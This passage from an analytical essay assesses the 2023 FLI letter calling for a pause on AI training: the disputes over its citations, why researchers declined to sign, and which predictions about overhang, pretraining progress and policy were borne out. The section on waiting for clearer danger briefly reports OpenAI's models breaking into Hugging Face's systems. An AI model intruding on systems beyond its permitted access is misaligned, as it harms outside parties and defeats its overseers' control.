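FLI supported the letter's first sentence, about the "profound risks" of AI with human-competitive intelligence, with a footnote listing twelve books and papers. Four of the cited experts objected in a Reuters story, and three of them, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, had co-written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, one of the listed papers. Mitchell told Reuters that FLI had treated many questionable ideas as given and set out priorities that suited its own supporters.

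The fourth was Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose case was more awkward for FLI because her paper was about existential risk. She had argued that the AI systems already in use could make nuclear war or climate change harder to handle by affecting how people make decisions. She told Reuters that such systems don't have to be anywhere near human-level to do that. She also thought it was "pretty rich" for Musk to sign a letter warning about propaganda, given reports that misinformation on Twitter had risen since he bought it.

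Tegmark replied that when FLI cites someone, it is only claiming that they endorse that sentence. Footnotes normally work this way, and FLI didn't need anyone's permission to cite a published paper. But these two papers don't support the sentence very well. Bender and her co-authors were writing about the language models of 2020, which nobody thought could compete with humans in general ability, and Bender said the risks in the paper had never been about AI being too powerful. Dori-Hacohen argued that the danger doesn't depend on human-level ability. FLI could have avoided the argument by citing both papers further down, next to its question about propaganda.

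Most of the other works in the footnote do fit the sentence, and some of the people who wrote them supported the letter. Russell and Tegmark are confirmed signers, and Michael K. Cohen is on the early copy of the list. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who was also cited, told Reuters that he stood by what FLI had written because it was sensible to consider unlikely but devastating events. But nobody on either version of the list lists his organisation as their employer. He was defending the letter's account of the risks, and may or may not have wanted the pause.

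Only three of the twelve lead authors appear to have signed, but FLI chose the works because they described dangers, and many people who agreed about the dangers didn't want a six-month pause.

### Whether FLI should have asked first

According to Zvi, Eth wasn't against the letter once it existed, but he thought FLI had made a mistake in carrying it out. He thought FLI should have consulted the effective altruism community, many of whose members worked on AI safety or funded it. Judging by Zvi's answer, consulting them would have taken about two months.

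Zvi strongly disagreed. He was happy for organisers to collect feedback and to take it seriously if it was very negative, but he didn't think a community should be able to veto such a letter, especially one that had spent years doing very little. If asking people means asking for their permission, he wrote, "then you can't ask". He also thought two months was a long time when AI was moving so fast, and he had been writing about it for less time than that himself. He expected that a draft passed around the community would leak, and that opponents would attack it before it had any signatures in its support.

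He was probably right about leaks. FLI's finished letter leaked within days while still under embargo, and a draft would have had to stay secret for much longer.

The argument about delay is less convincing. Even Tallinn thought the letter would have gained from several more weeks of work. The Center for AI Safety published its statement two months later and still got the heads of three labs to sign and a great deal of press coverage. But the statement may have benefited from the attention FLI had already drawn to the subject, so we can't be sure FLI would have done as well by waiting until May.

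Besides consulting Bengio, Russell and the nonprofit heads, FLI could have sent the text to ten more people who were likely to dislike it and given them two days to respond, without giving anyone a veto. Pace would presumably have said that he couldn't sign the sentence about protocols or the one about governments. He would probably also have asked how FLI was going to check the signatures, which was the question it most needed to hear before the launch.

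### How many people refused for these reasons

No safety researcher is known to have declined mainly because of FLI, Musk or the fake names. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Steven Byrnes and Jessica Taylor gave reasons about the letter's text or the pause itself. Pace came closest to declining over the signature list, which he criticised in detail, but he was offering to fix it, and his stated reasons for refusing concerned protocols and governments.

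Others raised the list as one complaint among several. One LessWrong commenter called it "a pretty big mistake" not to make the names verifiable, but listed this fifth of six objections, after the vagueness of the dangers and the absence of the main labs. Another thought the letter would do harm by antagonising the researchers who build more capable AI, and that the unchecked names would make their reaction worse. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one person was especially bothered by the unverified signatures but still supported the letter.

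Musk came up even less often as a reason to stay away. One forum user wondered whether effective altruists, who had recently become wary of controversial figures, would want to avoid a letter with "a wild card like Elon" on it. The user also worried that critics would dismiss it as a list of losing AI developers trying to regain control. Somebody replied that with enough signatures, everyone would find a few people on the list they admired. The first user wasn't persuaded, thinking people were now more likely to avoid a cause over one person they disliked than to join it over one they admired, but decided they would probably sign.

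Zvi counted poor execution and the failure to get the right people to sign among the bad arguments against the letter, because neither affects whether a pause is a good idea. He is right about that, but both are more relevant to the decision to sign. Signatories add their reputations to a list, and they can reasonably care who else is on it and whether those people are real.

These doubts probably mattered more than public statements suggest, because it is easier to publish an argument about overhang than to write that you don't want your name next to Musk's. Some researchers may also have waited for FLI to sort out its list and then never gone back to the letter. But distrust of FLI can't have been a lasting obstacle for very many people. Nate Soares and Daniel Kokotajlo both signed FLI's 2025 statement on superintelligence, which has 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the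 pause letter.

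## Which side's expectations were borne out

No lab paused, as most people on both sides had expected, so nobody found out what six months without bigger training runs would have done, and much of that argument is still open. But some events since 2023 support one side's expectations over the other's.

### Effects on governments and the public

A year after the letter, FLI claimed fairly little for it. Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, wrote that it had "sparked a global debate", but that the AI companies hadn't paused and had, if anything, sped up. He welcomed what governments had done since the letter. President Biden had ordered developers to share safety test results with the US government, 28 countries had promised at a summit in Britain to cooperate on safe AI, and the European Parliament had passed the EU's AI Act. Aguirre didn't say that the letter had caused any of this, and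 he thought the most powerful AI was still "largely ungoverned".

He was right to be careful. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nearly two years before the letter. The American order and the British summit came after it, but by then ChatGPT and GPT-4 had given governments plenty of reason to act. The nearest thing to a direct link is Ian Hogarth, the investor on the early copy of the signature list, who was running Britain's AI taskforce by the time of the summit. But Hogarth was already well known for writing about AI, so ministers hardly needed the letter to find him. If the letter did help bring about Biden's order, the effect didn't last, because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

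The case that the letter changed public debate is stronger. Six months on, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that the organisers had failed to get a pause but might be succeeding in a longer effort to persuade the world to slow AI down. Its reporter thought the letter had "helped normalize" talking about deep fears of AI. Struckman and Kupiec had called the letter a "huge inflection point" when it was less than two months old. Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI?* concluded that the letter hadn't worked, but it was judging the letter by whether a pause had happened.

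Olle Häggström, who signed, told AIM, an Indian technology magazine, that he didn't consider the letter a failure. He said the signers had put AI risk on the public agenda, and he counted the interview itself as a success. The interview is weak evidence that the letter worked, since a reporter might well have called him about AI risk after ChatGPT anyway.

The letter's effect is very hard to separate from that of other events that spring. GPT-4's release, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement all came within about two months of the letter, so a comparison of polls from early March and June would have measured their combined effect. Aguirre also mentioned that the companies' leaders had since acknowledged the risks in interviews, joint statements and Senate hearings. But FLI's own footnotes in March 2023 cite Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis already acknowledging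 them, so the letter can't have started this.

The letter probably brought forward a debate that GPT-4 would have caused anyway, and made it easier for researchers to join in. Jaan Tallinn and Max Tegmark said they wanted roughly that. A poll that had asked the same question every few days from early March to the end of May could show whether worry jumped after 29 March or had been climbing since GPT-4 came out. Officials' drafts and emails would show whether anyone working on Biden's order had the letter in mind. Checking whether any company slowed down a little, as Peter Reiner believed, would require the labs' planned dates for training runs and releases from before and after the letter.

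### Whether it was a false alarm

Leopold Aschenbrenner's worry about crying wolf depended on two predictions, that the next few models would be fairly harmless and that people would then take later warnings less seriously because of the letter.

The first expectation was mostly right. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and it didn't cause a catastrophe. Some people in the field had expected much faster progress. In September 2023, Tegmark told Albergotti that company leaders and leading researchers had shortened their forecasts from decades to one or two years. Yet in July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, now signed by 1,386 lab employees, still said only that their companies "could be close" to automating AI research.

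There is some evidence for the second prediction too. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI. The Internet Governance Project at Georgia Tech (IGP, 2026) began its reply with the 2023 letter. It said FLI had wanted a pause before runaway AI destroyed humanity, and pointed out that three years later "humans are still around". It treated Anthropic's post as a revival of the same idea with apparently more rational arguments.

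This is unfair to FLI, which had asked whether we should risk losing control of our civilisation but hadn't said that we would lose it by 2026. The attack is no less effective for being unfair, though, and Aschenbrenner was worried about how people would remember the letter, not about what FLI had claimed. But IGP hardly needed the letter. Its main argument was that rival governments wouldn't trust each other enough to stop, and that nobody could force a large country to comply. IGP had published that argument more than a year earlier and would presumably have used it against Anthropic anyway.

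Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the pause letter, but when FLI published its statement on superintelligence in October 2025, he wrote of his earlier reaction, "This was a mistake. I was wrong." He said the letter had weakened the effect of the extinction statement that followed it, which he thought far better, and that for years people had used the letter "as a club" to mock anyone who suggested that advanced AI might be dangerous. They claimed that any such person must have wanted a pause in 2023 or must want one now, which he said was usually false.

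His second reason is more convincing than his first. IGP clearly used the letter this way in its article, and Zvi, who follows AI policy every week, has probably seen many more examples. But it is hard to tell how much the letter hurt the extinction statement. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all signed that statement two months later, so the letter evidently hadn't deterred them. It may even have helped by making a statement without demands look moderate. Zvi's complaint could still be true of the years that followed, when opponents lumped the two documents together.

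Critics determined to treat every warning as a demand to stop AI might have done so without the letter, though having a real demand from 2023 to point to must help them. Zvi reported that many opponents of *Pacing the Frontier* began by ignoring the difference between preparing for a slowdown and asking for one.

A fairly inexpensive experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could show a new warning about AI to two random groups of legislative staff, after reminding one group that a thousand experts had asked for a pause in 2023. If the reminded group trusted the warning less, Aschenbrenner and Zvi would be right about the damage. If it trusted the warning more because experts had been worried for so long, the result would support Tallinn's view.

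### Waiting for clearer danger

Matthew Barnett thought any delay should be saved until AI was close to being dangerous, and he expected that point to be fairly obvious. Aguirre took the opposite view in his review, comparing the labs' approach to braking only once the front wheels are over the edge of a cliff.

Events in July 2026 partly tested these expectations. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, several outside safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the episode may have crossed the threshold that OpenAI's policies call "critical". OpenAI had promised to pause development at that level until it could build better controls, but it hadn't confirmed whether the models had reached it, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the promise applied.

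Barnett was partly right, however. The danger was obvious enough to help persuade over a thousand lab employees to ask for a way to slow down, and it changed some minds about timing. Before the break-in, Zvi would have opposed forcing labs to slow down, because he thought it was premature and not feasible with the tools available. Afterwards he wrote that OpenAI might need to halt and fix severe misalignment problems, and that Altman had said on a podcast that the company had at least partly done so. A partial halt at one company after an accident is closer to what Barnett described than to what FLI asked for.

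Zvi also quoted a commenter called Nick who used to think slowing down was pointless. Nick said that pausing for a year at GPT-2 would have changed nothing, but that AI agents had since sped up the best alignment researchers so much that six extra months might now decide the outcome. This supports people like Nora Belrose who thought researchers needed more capable models to make progress. Nobody knows whether people will tolerate only a limited total amount of delay, but if so, a pause in 2023 would have used up six months of it when delay was less useful.

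Barnett's side would win this argument if a lab reached a threshold it had published beforehand, stopped, and let outsiders check that it had stopped. A serious accident at a lab that did not know it was near its threshold would support Aguirre.

### Bigger training runs or better research

Steven Byrnes expected a limit on large training runs to push researchers towards new methods, which he thought were more dangerous. Nobody imposed such a limit, so his prediction was not directly tested. But for nearly three years after GPT-4, one part of OpenAI's work accidentally went through something a little like a pause.

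That part was pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text before any reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss, also expressed as perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts unseen text after this stage, so lower is better. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's own figures going back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He hoped labs could use the measure to set shared safety standards.

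METR, which grew out of the Alignment Research Center's model-testing team, analysed the figures two days later. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) covers 13 models, all tested on the same unseen text from OpenAI's codebase. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

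The slow stretch is more useful for judging the letter. GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 with much the same pretraining loss, according to Zvi's post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). Zvi concluded that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from the later stages of training and from reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. GPT-4.5, which was simply larger, was an exception. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) likewise found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and attributes this to reasoning models.

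All this counts against the view that stopping bigger models would stop progress. The vagueness of FLI's phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" also mattered. Read literally, it would have covered o3, but under the FAQ's suggestion to use total training computation as a proxy, o3 might have been exempt, depending on the threshold. However, OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, about a year after a six-month pause would have ended. Substitution on this scale is therefore an objection to a long pause, and the evidence doesn't show that much of it could have happened by the autumn of 2023.

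Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* is the closest anyone has come to quantifying the other route. Ivanov fitted an equation that predicts a model's capability score from its pretraining loss and release date, using 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. With loss held constant, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of the progress would have continued without any improvement in pretraining. The uncertainty is large, with a range from 35% to 75%.

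If that applied to the frontier labs, a six-month freeze on pretraining would have delayed their progress by about three months, with a range of six weeks to four months. Even this estimate is probably too high, because Ivanov studied companies that were free to improve pretraining and did so. Companies that couldn't would presumably have put more people on everything else, which is the substitution Byrnes predicted, and the estimate doesn't include that extra effort.

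Byrnes most feared a new kind of AI quite unlike language models, but OpenAI's progress after 2023, including its reasoning models, came from doing more with language models. He was right that limits on model size leave a lot of room for other progress, but his more frightening claim about where research leads is still untested.

The fast progress since February 2026 is relevant to the overhang. Under the usual scaling laws, labs get less and less improvement from each addition of computing power, so METR would have expected loss to fall more slowly over time. Something other than scale must have contributed. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggested that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it fixed the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and use a "compute overhang", the chips it had been unable to use well in pretraining. gw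 called this simple explanation the one to beat, but did not claim that it was definitely true.

If gw is right, this is very close to what Barnett said would happen when a long pause ended. Stalled pretraining was followed by a sudden jump. But the jump was in pretraining loss, and it isn't clear that the models' abilities jumped as sharply. METR researchers noted in December that two broad indexes of capability don't show the same break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). They suggested that models may differ in how well they use longer answers. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the curve's shape came from how OpenAI measured loss, but Zvi doubted this. One criticism was that OpenAI had tested its models only on code, but that probably doesn't matter much, because Ivanov's results were about the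 same on code as on ordinary web text.

The stall also lasted about four times as long as the pause FLI asked for, so it is weak evidence about an overhang after six months. The next few models should show whether gw's explanation is right. If it is, the backlog of old ideas will eventually run out and loss should go back to falling slowly. If loss keeps falling this fast through 2027, a more likely cause is that AI has begun to speed up research.

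FLI's pause would have let OpenAI go on collecting and cleaning data, and Zvi had predicted that OpenAI would do so. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used less than a millionth of the computation that outsiders estimate went into GPT-4, however, so the results may not carry over to models of that size.

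Research also depends partly on scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses improvements that do little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In an example with invented numbers, one technique improves efficiency by 10% in a small run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times bigger. Labs that couldn't do large runs would gain less from such ideas, which is a point in favour of the signers. Davidson guesses that the effect on research progress is small, given how companies probably measure that progress, but has asked them to publish the data that would show it.

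By late 2026 the labs' chief scientists were having much the same argument. Pachocki had suggested that labs adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. As Lorica sums up Anthropic's concerns, a limit on pretraining would give labs a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could spend the waiting time looking for better ways to train. Kaplan was eager to agree on shared measures for slowing down, but his objection was close to the one Byrnes made in 2023.

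If labs do adopt such limits, researchers will then be able to test for substitution by repeating Ivanov's calculation on those labs' models. If capability at a given loss keeps rising at about half the old overall rate, the limit is working and labs aren't substituting much. If that rate climbs towards the old overall rate, Byrnes was right. Eliezer Yudkowsky, looking at OpenAI's figures, said that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. That seems fair to both sides, since neither the signers nor the decliners had forecast a model with GPT-4's pretraining loss but far greater abilities.

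### Who changed their minds

The signers whose later views are on record have mostly become more worried. David Krueger, whose name appears on the early copy of the letter, ran an academic alignment group in 2023 and has since founded Evitable, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. Krueger (2026) argued that preventing extinction should come before all other preparation for AI, because other preparations are useless if humanity dies out. In July 2026 he told Fortune it was "insane" to let AI improve itself and hand over control if nobody could show that it was aligned.

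Nate Soares's views haven't changed much, because he was already about as worried as anyone. He called *Pacing the Frontier* decent by the standards of 2024, but wrote that experts disagreed about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation was 2–20% or above 90%, and that officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed that way about its safety.

Yoshua Bengio had changed his mind before he signed the letter. He has since signed the extinction statement and FLI's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. He therefore seems to have shifted his emphasis from political manipulation and concentrated power towards the dangers that worried Soares.

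Views shifted more visibly among people who didn't sign. Hinton refused in 2023 because he thought China wouldn't stop, but he signed FLI's 2025 statement, which called for a prohibition with no end date. Altman had complained that FLI lacked technical nuance about where to pause. In November 2026 he said he hoped the field could agree on "common limits", according to Don't Worry About the Vase, and OpenAI had just published the kind of technical detail he had found missing. When Geoff Penington of OpenAI signed *Pacing the Frontier*, he wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, and now rather wished they were harder to find.

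These people should not be counted as converts to the pause letter. Zvi became more open to slowing AI down but also more critical of the letter. Altman still hasn't agreed to stop anything on a particular date. Hinton signed a statement about superintelligence, which hardly anyone in March 2023 thought OpenAI was about to build. AI had also become much more capable by 2026, so someone could consistently support a slowdown then and still believe that a pause at GPT-4 was premature.

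To find out who has changed sides, someone would have to ask both signers and decliners whether they would sign the same letter knowing only what they knew in March 2023, and whether they would sign it now, with today's best models in place of GPT-4. Zvi has similarly suggested asking the people who signed the extinction statement in 2023 to reaffirm it, because he thinks many of them have since become much worse on AI risk.
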